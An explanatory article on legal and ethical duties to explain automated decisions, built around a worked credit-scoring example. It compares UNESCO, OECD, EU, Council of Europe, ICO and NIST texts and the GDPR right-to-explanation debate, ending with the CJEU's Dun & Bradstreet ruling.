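# Explainability obligations for automated decisions: inputs, outputs and the working of each component

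## What there is to explain

Explainability obligations are duties to make automated decisions understandable. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely prepares, such as whether to grant a loan or which benefit claims to investigate. These duties appear in ethics guidelines, data protection and consumer credit law, and newer statutes on artificial intelligence (AI). They fall on the provider, which supplies a decision system, and on the deployer, which uses it to make decisions.

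An automated decision seldom comes from a single piece of software. Data arrive from several sources, one or more models turn them into numbers, a rule turns a number into a yes or a no, and often an employee confirms the result. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by the organisation's General Conference in November 2021, accordingly applies explainability to the outcome and to the input, output, functioning and contribution of each "algorithmic building block". Lawyers, computer scientists and regulators disagree about how much of this an organisation can explain, and to whom.

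### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for a loan and lets the lender see her bank account. Her application passes through four components (identifiable parts of the decision system). First, a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, identifies the debt repayments among her bank transactions and outputs a debt ratio, the share of her income that goes on repaying debts. A scorecard then awards points for the debt ratio, her record of paying on time and the length of her credit history, and adds them up. A rule approves any application with 200 points or more. Finally, a loan officer signs the decision.

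| | Applicant | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| Debt ratio | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 215 | 370 |

The applicant is 40 points short, so the lender refuses the loan. She is the affected person, the person the decision is about. She may want to contest the refusal, that is, to challenge it and try to have it corrected or reversed.

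### Input, output, functioning and contribution

An input is what a component or a whole system receives. The lender's system receives bank transactions and credit records, but the scorecard receives a debt ratio produced by the classifier rather than the transactions themselves. In a technical specification on explainability, the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) point out that a model's input features need not match anything the user entered, because there can be several layers of processing in between. An applicant who learns that her debt ratio counted against her never supplied that number, and she cannot check it without seeing how the classifier labelled her transactions.

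A component's output is whatever it passes on or decides. The refusal is the output of the whole chain, and the debt ratio and the 160 points are intermediate outputs. Intermediate outputs matter because an applicant with 199 points and one with 60 get the same refusal, which doesn't show how close either came to approval.

Functioning is the way a component turns its input into its output, and it is much easier to follow in some components than in others. The scorecard is a readable model, simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly (researchers say "inherently interpretable"). Anyone with the points table can reproduce the 160. The classifier may be a neural network with millions of parameters, and listing them all would not help people understand how it works. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), an issue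 paper from a Brussels research centre on regulation, makes the same point about large language models, whose parameters specify them completely but do little for human understanding. For a component like this, an engineer can describe the training data and the error rates, or use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's result that a separate method computes afterwards.

Contribution is how much, and in which direction, an input or a component moved the final result. Even on a scorecard that only adds points, contribution depends on what the applicant is compared with. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant lost 30 points on payment history, 20 on debt ratio and 5 on length of credit history, so payment history lowered her score the most. Compared with the maximum score, she lost 60, 80 and 70 points, so payment history lowered it the least. Both sets of figures are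 correct. For models too complex to analyze by hand, researchers estimate contributions with feature attribution, a kind of post-hoc explanation that assigns a number to each input.

Components also contribute to the decision, and a list of points does not show how. Suppose the classifier mislabelled a monthly transfer to the applicant's sister as a loan repayment. With the correct label, the applicant's debt ratio would have earned 80 points instead of 40, her total would have been exactly 200, and the rule would have approved the loan. The scorecard added the points correctly and the rule applied the right threshold, so the lender could describe both accurately and still leave out the error that led to the refusal. The officer's contribution is harder to establish. An officer who signs every result contributes nothing, but a reviewer could not tell this from a single file.

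### One decision and the whole system

The refusal of the sister's transfer is a single decision. Whether the classifier makes the same mistake with everyone who sends money to relatives is a question about the system, and it needs a different kind of explanation. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) separates the two kinds in a form that much of the later literature has kept. An explanation of system functionality covers the system's general logic, purpose and expected consequences. An explanation of a specific decision covers the reasons and individual circumstances of one case, such as the weight each item of data carried.

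Wachter and colleagues, who also used credit scoring as their example, added that a lender can describe only the system before a decision, since the reasons for a particular result do not yet exist. Afterwards it can explain both the system and the result. They allowed an exception for a simple model that the lender discloses fully, because people can then in principle predict the reasons for their own result. The invented lender only partly meets this condition. With a published points table, the applicant could work out her points for payment history and length of credit history before applying, but the debt ratio would still depend on labels that she cannot foresee.

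Computer scientists usually call an explanation of the whole system "global" and an explanation of one result "local". CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), by Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas, uses these two terms to avoid the dispute over definitions ("XAI" means explainable AI). A global explanation, as they describe it, relies largely on documents about how the system works, its weaknesses and its approved uses. A local explanation answers a question like "Why was my loan denied?" A counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, is normally local.

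*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance for organisations from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), makes a slightly different distinction. Outcome-based explanations cover what happened in a particular decision, while process-based explanations cover how the organisation governed the system during design and use. A lender could therefore give a full process-based explanation, naming the people who approved the classifier and listing the checks they ran, while saying very little about how the classifier works.

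### Transparency, traceability, interpretability, explainability

These four words recur throughout the law and the research. In their plainest senses, transparency is the availability of information about a system, and traceability is the ability to follow a result back through records, for instance to the version of the classifier that ran on a given day. Interpretability is how well a person can make sense of a model or its output, and explainability is a system's ability to give reasons that a given audience can understand. A system can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, the lender could publish the classifier's code and log every step, but its staff might still be unable to say why the classifier counted a transfer to a sister as a debt.

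Few sources keep to these senses. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached the decision, and interpretability "why", including what the result means to the user. ISO/IEC use "explainability" to cover interpretability as well, and keep transparency separate. In the AI Act's *Recital 27*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's main AI statute, transparency includes both traceability and explainability.

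The differences have practical effects. CERRE's 2025 paper quotes a widely used academic definition under which a model is transparent if it is understandable by itself. A simple scorecard that a lender keeps secret would meet that definition but fail NIST's test, which concerns the information available to the people who deal with the system. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still found the terminology inconsistent, with some researchers separating interpretability from explainability and others treating them as synonyms. Seven of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) regarded the two words as interchangeable. A reader of any law or guideline will therefore learn more by checking which object it covers, and for whom, than by relying on the label.

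In the ISO/IEC specification, an explanation can express either a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to support the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the applicant also had an unpaid court judgment that no component looked at. A letter citing the judgment might justify the refusal, but it would not be faithful, because it would not correctly describe what the system did.

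### Who needs to know what

Maxwell and Dumas reviewed European legal requirements and found four audiences for explanations: the data science team, the human operator, the affected person, and a group of regulators, judges and auditors. The last group is worth splitting for the loan, since an auditor examines one lender closely and a regulator oversees many.

| Reader | Task | What the reader needs to know |
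|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Accept the refusal, contest it or apply again | Which items cost her points, whether the data behind them are right, what would change the result |
| Loan officer | Sign or query the result, often within minutes | Whether anything in this file is doubtful, such as an uncertain label on a large transfer |
| Auditor | Check that the system works as the lender claims | Versions, logs and test results for each component, and how the components connect |
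| Regulator | Enforce the law across many lenders | Whether the inputs are lawful, how refusals fall across groups, who is responsible for each component |
| Engineer | Find and repair faults | Which transactions the classifier gets wrong, and what in its data or design causes the errors |

These readers differ in time and expertise as much as in their tasks. Maxwell and Dumas note that an engineer at the design stage is an expert with few time limits, that an officer has to choose a course of action quickly, and that a person contesting a decision may have longer to study the details. Extra detail can make an explanation less useful to the officer, but simplifying it leaves out information that some readers will need. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) goes further and argues that an explanation made for one role is useless to the others. In its example of a diagnosis from an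 X-ray, the radiologist needs the visual features, other physicians need the interpretation, and the developer needs the model's weights and activations.

ISO/IEC apply similar reasoning to a developer and a loan applicant. An explanation of the system's inner workings is useful to the developer, who can change the system. The applicant can change only some of her own circumstances, so a good explanation for her picks out inputs that she understands and controls, and it may put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the inner workings. This helps someone planning a second application but could mislead someone who suspects an error, because the error may lie in the part that the simpler account leaves out. The same reader may therefore need two explanations. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) criticises sorting explanations by the reader's role for this reason and sorts them by question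 instead, separating "why not a different result?" from "how could I get a different result?"

CERRE's 2025 paper describes two sets of documents under the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, meaning those in the use categories subject to the Act's main duties. Technical documentation records how engineers built, tested and connected a system and its components, so that authorities can check compliance. Instructions for use give the deployer only a selection of that material, which keeps them readable and can protect trade secrets. Neither is written for the applicant. Model cards, short public documents about a model's intended uses, data and test results, usually leave out the processing around the model, so a card for the classifier might omit the scorecard and the 200-point rule.

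Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how well shared documents serve different readers. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, they surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of users thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. About a third of users (32%) knew of model cards, compared with 76% of builders. These figures apply only loosely to credit, because the respondents were judging tools they had chosen to use, unlike people scored by a lender. All three groups shared the same top priorities, accuracy and privacy, and differed most in what they believed was available to them. The task mattered as well as the role. The share of builders who wanted at least one governance feature, such as an independent audit, was 56% when they were judging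 an answer and 77% when they were choosing between models.

### Four views of the duty

There are four main views on what organisations should have to do. The first is that the lender owes the applicant a reason for the refusal that she can understand and use to contest it or do better next time. The second is that the lender should keep a record of every component and its connections, so that an auditor or regulator can reconstruct how the 160 points came about. The third, which is stricter, is that only readable models should make decisions this serious, which would rule out the classifier if nobody could follow its calculation. The fourth is that regulators should test the system's results, including its errors and its treatment of different groups, and rely much less on explanations of how it works.

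## What ethics guidance asks for

UNESCO's Recommendation calls for reasons that the refused applicant can understand and for an account of every component, though not equally strongly. It is voluntary, and member states choose the laws or other measures that give effect to it, so the applicant could not enforce the Recommendation alone against the lender. Paragraphs 37 to 40, on transparency and explainability, matter most for her.

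### Paragraphs 37 to 40

According to paragraph 37, transparency matters because a lack of it can stop people from effectively challenging decisions based on AI outputs, and so may infringe their right to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

Under paragraph 38, people should know when an organisation makes a decision with the help of AI, and they should then be able to ask for explanatory information. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons and be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. The paragraph applies even if AI only informed the decision, so it would still cover a refusal signed by the loan officer.

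Under paragraph 39, information should suit the people who receive it. It "may" include the factors behind a specific decision and, where there are serious threats to human rights, code or datasets.

Paragraph 40 of UNESCO's Recommendation defines explainability first as making the outcome intelligible. UNESCO does not define "intelligible"; a workable sense is "stated so that the intended reader can understand it and act on it". The definition also covers "the input, output and the functioning of each algorithmic building block" and how each block contributes to the outcome. This is the broadest demand in the Recommendation, but it is part of a definition and contains no "should". The next sentence does, stating that outcomes and the sub-processes behind them "should aim to be understandable and traceable, appropriate to the context". An account of each component is therefore an aim, and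 the context can reduce how much detail is expected.

The paragraph ends with its firmest demand, that a meaningful explanation should come with any decision that led to the action taken, unless the effect on the end user is "temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". Nobody has to request the explanation, and the sentence has no exception for context. However, it does not define "meaningful" in terms of the building blocks, so a lender could give a meaningful explanation of a lasting decision without describing the classifier.

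The threshold is also easy to dispute, because any one of the three conditions seems enough to avoid the demand. The lender could argue that a refusal is temporary, since the applicant can apply again in six months. If she needed the money to keep her home, she could answer that six months is too late. UNESCO provides no test for settling such a dispute.

Three further questions stay open:

- **Who must explain.** The duties fall on "AI actors", a term that covers anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, from researchers to companies. Suppose the lender bought its classifier from a software firm. The firm knows how the classifier assigns labels and the lender holds the applicant's file, but paragraph 40 does not divide the work between them.
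- **To whom.** The end user of the lender's software is arguably the loan officer, and UNESCO itself lists end users among the AI actors. Paragraph 38 makes it hard to read the applicant out of the duty altogether, since it gives individuals access to reasons. For the account of each component, the text names no reader at all.
- **In what detail.** Paragraph 70 leaves this to member states, which should set clear requirements that take account of the field, the intended use, the audience and what is feasible.

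### How the wording arose

The idea of explaining each building block came from UNESCO's appointed experts, before governments or the public had commented. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics*, a background paper for their first session in April 2020, warned that transparency and explainability are often confused. By mid-May the 24 experts had produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which covered the "input, output and behaviour" of each block and how each block contributed to the outcome.

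That version referred to the explainability of AI "models", while later ones refer to "systems", which changes what counts as a building block. A building block of a model might be one layer of a neural network, while that of a system is more naturally a whole model or rule, such as the lender's classifier or its 200-point threshold. The later change from "behaviour" to "functioning" may matter too. An auditor can describe a component's behaviour by running test cases and recording the results, but describing its "functioning" seems to require explaining how it produces those results.

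In May 2020, the experts wrote that transparency does not usually include sharing code or datasets. They revised the text after a public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated September, stated that transparency might require sharing them where serious harm to human rights was foreseeable. It also gave people a "right to be aware" of decisions made on the basis of algorithms but, like the May text, had no sentence on lasting decisions.

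Member states then negotiated the text in 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that some wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The states kept privacy as a right but agreed to stop describing notice of algorithmic processing as one. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which they approved on 25 June, says instead that people "should be fully informed". It also weakens the demand on outcomes and sub-processes from "should be understandable" to "should aim to be understandable".

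Other changes between September 2020 and June 2021 favoured the affected person. The June text added access to reasons, a staff member who can correct a decision, a commitment by AI actors to develop explainable algorithms, and an explanation to accompany lasting decisions. It dropped the word "right" and became somewhat weaker on components, but the additions make up most of what an applicant could use. UNESCO's General Conference adopted paragraph 40 in November 2021 without substantive changes.

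During the negotiations, according to UNESCO's rapporteur, Singapore objected that a general requirement to share code or datasets, without specifying who should receive them, might infringe privacy and intellectual property rights and weaken cybersecurity. The other states considered the sentence on sharing important and kept it, and the adopted version still doesn't specify a recipient.

### Explicability and the European guidelines

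The field in which UNESCO's experts were working already had a name for much of this duty, "explicability". *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) added it to four principles taken from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The argument for adding it is that the other four principles depend on it. Nobody can judge whether the lender's classifier is fair without some understanding of what it does, and a finding of unfairness achieves little if nobody is held responsible.

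UNESCO treats explainability and responsibility as separate principles and says only that they "relate closely". Combining them helps the applicant, because an explanation is of limited use if she has nobody to take it to. But "how does it work?" is a question about the whole system, so a lender could answer it with a general description of its scoring process and never mention her transfer to her sister.

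The European Commission's independent High-Level Expert Group on AI made explicability one of the four principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Like UNESCO, the group tied explanation to the ability to contest a decision, but it was more open about the technical limits. It accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these "black box" models, it suggested other measures, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious an error would be.

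UNESCO's text softens the component duty but offers no such fallback. If nobody could explain the classifier's label, the European guidelines would direct the lender to logs and audits. These might help an auditor find the error, but the applicant would still not get a reason.

The guidelines go further than UNESCO's in another respect. PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a guidance page from a European research project, quotes their transparency requirement as covering "the data, the system and the business models". The group wanted organisations to document how they gather and label data, and to explain the human decisions around a system, including how far the system shapes the organisation's own choices. That would include the role of the loan officer who signs every result, which UNESCO's phrase "algorithmic building block" does not naturally cover.

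The guidelines remain voluntary. Recital 27 of the AI Act refers to them, but the Act's binding duties, including those on technical documentation, are in its articles.

### The OECD principle and the Council of Europe convention

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. Under the original wording of principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The OECD (2024) later reviewed the principle and concluded that it was still relevant but needed to be clearer about what information organisations should provide and to whom.

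The current version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised on 3 May 2024, treats understanding an output and challenging it as separate aims. To help affected people understand an output, organisations should explain in plain terms, "where feasible and useful", where the data or other input came from and which "factors, processes and/or logic" produced the result. They should also give people adversely affected by an output information that enables them to challenge it.

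The revision strengthens the affected person's position in some ways and weakens it in others. Plain information is now meant for everyone affected, including people who received a favourable decision, and it includes the sources of data, which the 2019 wording did not mention. But it is now asked for only "where feasible and useful", and "and/or" could let an organisation give the factors and leave out the logic. The information for a challenge no longer has to be plain, but the new condition does not apply to it. An organisation that finds a plain explanation unfeasible therefore still has to supply enough information for a challenge, subject to the principle's general allowance for context and the state of the art.

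The OECD deals with records separately, in Principle 1.5 on accountability, where it asks for datasets, processes and decisions to be traceable so that organisations can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. Unlike UNESCO, it does not ask for an account of each component's contribution. Its Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding. By December 2023, the 38 OECD members and eight non-members had adhered to it.

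The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose a treaty. Ó Fathaigh noted that its foreign ministers agreed on 17 May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

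Under Article 8 of the convention, states must have "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and the risks. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires states to ensure that organisations document relevant information and give it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to affected persons. The information must be sufficient for those persons to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, but the article does not list inputs, factors or components that it must cover.

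The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It also gives states more discretion over private companies than over public authorities. Each state must address the risks from private companies, but it can either apply the convention's obligations to them directly or take other measures, so a private lender's obligations would depend on national law.

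### Attempts to make the duty usable

In its 2024 review, the OECD noted broad agreement that explainability is important but said it was complex to put into practice. Three sets of tools are meant to turn the principle into tasks.

The UK's ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* in 2020. They divided explanations into six types, which the lender could apply as follows:

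| Type | What the lender would explain |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the score was 160 and why that led to a refusal |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs each part, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which transactions and credit records it used, and what data trained the classifier |
| Fairness | What it did to prevent bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the classifier is |
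| Impact | How it considered the effects of a refusal on her and on others |

Organisations choose which types of explanation to put first by considering the setting, the effect on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. In most cases the guidance prioritises rationale and responsibility, which closely match the two questions in explicability. The rationale type also resembles UNESCO's building blocks, since it includes how a system's components turned inputs into an output, but the organisation then has to translate this into reasons for the person who receives the decision. The guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

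NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312, 2021) sets tests for an explanation rather than listing what it should contain. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation), in a form that the intended recipients understand (meaningful). The explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough (knowledge limits).

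NIST separated the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A letter that correctly gave the applicant's debt ratio as the reason for the decision would be an accurate explanation even though the ratio was wrong. The principle of knowledge limits might have prevented the error, if the classifier had had low confidence about the transfer and had sent it to a person instead of labelling it. NIST's report imposes no duties. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 refers to the report for further detail.

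UNESCO's ethical impact assessment evaluates an AI system as a whole. Under paragraph 53 of the Recommendation, governments should set up a procedure for assessing AI systems, particularly those of public authorities. The procedure should make systems auditable, traceable and explainable enough for assessors to examine the algorithms, data and design processes, and it should include external review. Such an assessment would be well suited to checking how often the classifier mislabels family transfers, but it would not give the applicant reasons for her own refusal.

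The assessment was also contentious. In September 2020 UNESCO's experts proposed a "globally accepted methodology". The final text promises a UNESCO methodology for "interested" member states, and UNESCO's rapporteur recorded Russia's position that the assessment should be available only "upon request". The tool, which UNESCO published in 2023, is a voluntary set of questions, mainly for public bodies buying or developing AI systems.

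### The texts compared

The table uses the four terms from the loan example. "General" means that a text covers the matter only as part of a broader request for information.

| Text | Input | Output | Functioning | Contribution | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, paragraphs 38–40 | Of each building block | The outcome, and the output of each block | Of each block | Of each block to the outcome | People affected; none named for the blocks |
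| Floridi and colleagues | General | General | How the system works | General | None named in the principle |
| EU expert group | Data, including gathering and labelling | The system's decisions | Technical processes and related human decisions | Input factors where possible; the system's influence on the organisation | People affected, regulators, researchers |
| OECD, principle 1.3 | Sources, where feasible and useful | Prediction, content, recommendation or decision | Processes and/or logic, on the same condition | Factors, but no weights | People affected; more for those adversely affected |
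| Council of Europe | General | General | General | General | Authorised bodies; affected persons where appropriate |
| ICO and Turing Institute | Data in the case and in training | The decision | How components turn inputs into outputs | The most significant features | Mainly the person who receives the decision |
| NIST's four principles | General | Evidence or reasons | The system's process | Must be correct if the explanation includes it | The intended recipients |
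| UNESCO's impact assessment | Data | Effects on people and society | Algorithms and design | General | Assessors and, where appropriate, the public |

Only UNESCO asks for all four items for every building block, though its guidance is among the least clear about who should receive them. The Council of Europe's text hardly describes what the information should contain, but it specifies for states what the information must enable an affected person to do.

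### Two texts and one refusal

A lender that followed the OECD principle at its narrowest might write that it used the applicant's bank transactions and credit records, and that her payment history and debt ratio counted against her. That covers the sources and the factors, and because the principle uses "and/or", the lender could arguably leave out the scorecard and the 200-point rule. The applicant would know that her debt ratio was a problem but not that it included the transfers to her sister. The duty to enable a challenge should lead to a fuller letter, because she cannot dispute a label she has never seen. If that purpose is taken seriously, the lender would have to show her which transactions it counted as debt repayments.

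If the same lender applied UNESCO's definition in full, its letter would start with the classifier, listing the input transactions and the resulting labels and debt ratio. It would then give the 40 points that the ratio earned and the shortfall against the 200-point rule. The applicant could find the mislabelled transfer herself and see that it accounted for the 40 points she was missing.

But the lender could also read UNESCO's guidance narrowly. It could give the applicant a short letter of reasons, keep the component account for auditors, and argue that both were appropriate to the context. That letter might look almost the same as one written under the OECD's guidance. If the refusal counts as affecting her rights and freedoms, UNESCO's guidance would still give her access to a member of staff with the power to correct it. She could tell that person about her sister, which would give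 the lender a reason to check the classifier's labels.

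## The view that people are owed an understandable reason

The first argument for giving reasons to the affected person is that she can act on them. An applicant who is refused a loan can object to the label on the transfers to her sister only if she knows about the label. An auditor might find the same fault a year later and spare future applicants, but the first applicant would still be without the loan. Her rights to correct data, ask for a human review or go to court are of little use until she knows why she was refused.

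### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a moral argument for this view in *The Right to Explanation*. On her account, a limit on decision-makers' discretion counts as a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to people in power and to pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes planning ahead to meet the rules and holding decision-makers to account afterwards for mistakes or unfairness. Accountability supports planning, since it makes little sense to spend years building a credit record if an error can undo the work and nobody will correct it.

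One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

Vredenburgh's argument applies to any hierarchical institution that people cannot realistically avoid, whether or not it uses software. This includes private institutions that distribute important goods, and she mentions access to credit on fair terms as an interest that arises in societies built around private property. In such institutions a few people set the rules, while knowledge of the rules and the facts is spread among many. In the loan example, the lender's engineers know how the classifier works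 and its managers know why the threshold is 200 points, but only the applicant knows that the person receiving her money each month is her sister. If the lender keeps its reasons from her, it loses the help of the one person who could point out the mistake.

A duty to explain needs a standard for judging explanations. In their 2017 legal article *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles propose a functional standard, under which information is meaningful if it enables the person to do something, such as contest the decision. They accept that explanations also have value in themselves, as part of treating people as autonomous, but they think this value is a weak basis for a legal duty. People differ in how much they need to be told before they feel respected, and a vague interest in autonomy tends to lose to a concrete interest in trade secrets.

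Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Selbst and Powles had already accepted that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, organisations cannot lawfully use that technology for the purpose. That answer may have serious drawbacks. The objection also applies to some components more than others. Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to explain the rules they apply and the reasons for having them, and a lender can do this for its scorecard and its threshold without extracting anything from a model. The classifier's label is harder to explain, and it is also the component that contains the error.

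### Whether the GDPR contains the right

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for the information.

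These duties refer to Article 22, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards.

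In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a technical audience that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues replied that it would not, at least for individual decisions, because the right appears only in a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by themselves. The drafting history also suggested that the right was deliberately left out of the binding text. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the binding article, the Council of member states had preferred the recital, and the final text followed the Council.

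They also relied on their point that, before it has made a decision, an organisation can describe only the system. The organisation gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 at that stage, when it collects the data. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it should mean the same. In their view, people had only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. The applicant might then receive a leaflet stating that the lender considers payment history, debt ratio and length of credit history, with no information about her own 40 points.

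Selbst and Powles answered that this reading neglected the word "meaningful", which the GDPR had added to the wording of the older Data Protection Directive. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who has a complete explanation of the model and her own data can work out her own result. They allowed an exception for systems with a random element. Their argument holds for the scorecard but is weaker for the leaflet, because a leaflet is not a complete explanation and Wachter and colleagues had never claimed that the law required one. Selbst and Powles replied that a list of features without weights would not be meaningful, because it would not let anyone exercise her rights. The dispute therefore depended on the meaning of "meaningful", which only courts could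 settle.

In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) agreed that the GDPR includes a right to information about individual decisions, but thought that the debate over this right had obscured the wider system of accountability it belongs to. National courts have reached different results. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court read Article 15 in light of Article 22 and required the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022). In another case in 2023, the city's appeal court required companies to disclose only the weight that each factor carries across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026).

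### The refused phone contract

The case that decided the matter, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer, known in the court papers as CK, not creditworthy enough. The judgment recounts how long she had to pursue the reasons.

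CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, considered that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court.

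To enforce the ruling, the Vienna court had to know exactly what the company should hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as people in one age band might

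The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers, so the company would have to produce other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024) was the Court's Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule. He notes that this meant at least 25 comparable cases and that the expert did not want them anonymised, so CK would have seen other people's financial profiles.

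The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information the company disclosed to CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a perfectly clear explanation of the favourable score would not have helped her understand why she was refused a contract.

### When a score is itself a decision

The phone operator had refused CK, but she demanded an explanation from the company that scored her. The Court of Justice suspended her case until it had decided another, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), which concerned whether a scoring company makes a "decision" at all. In that case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

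In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court held that calculating the score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if the score is a probability that the person will meet future payment commitments and the lender or other recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there could be a gap in the person's legal protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. As Richard de la Tour points out, the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Wachter and colleagues had warned in 2017 that the article could equally be read as only a right to object.

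Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is a question of fact. The invented lender calculates its own score and has a loan officer sign the refusal, so the applicant would have to show that Article 22 still applies despite the signature. Selbst and Powles quote 2017 draft guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, which required human oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who signs everything would not meet that requirement.

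### What the Court of Justice required

On 27 February 2025, the Court held in CK's case that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot effectively use their right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so the information has to be good enough for that purpose. Like them, it also compared how the different language versions express "meaningful". Some stress usefulness and others importance or intelligibility, and the Court treated these senses as complementary.

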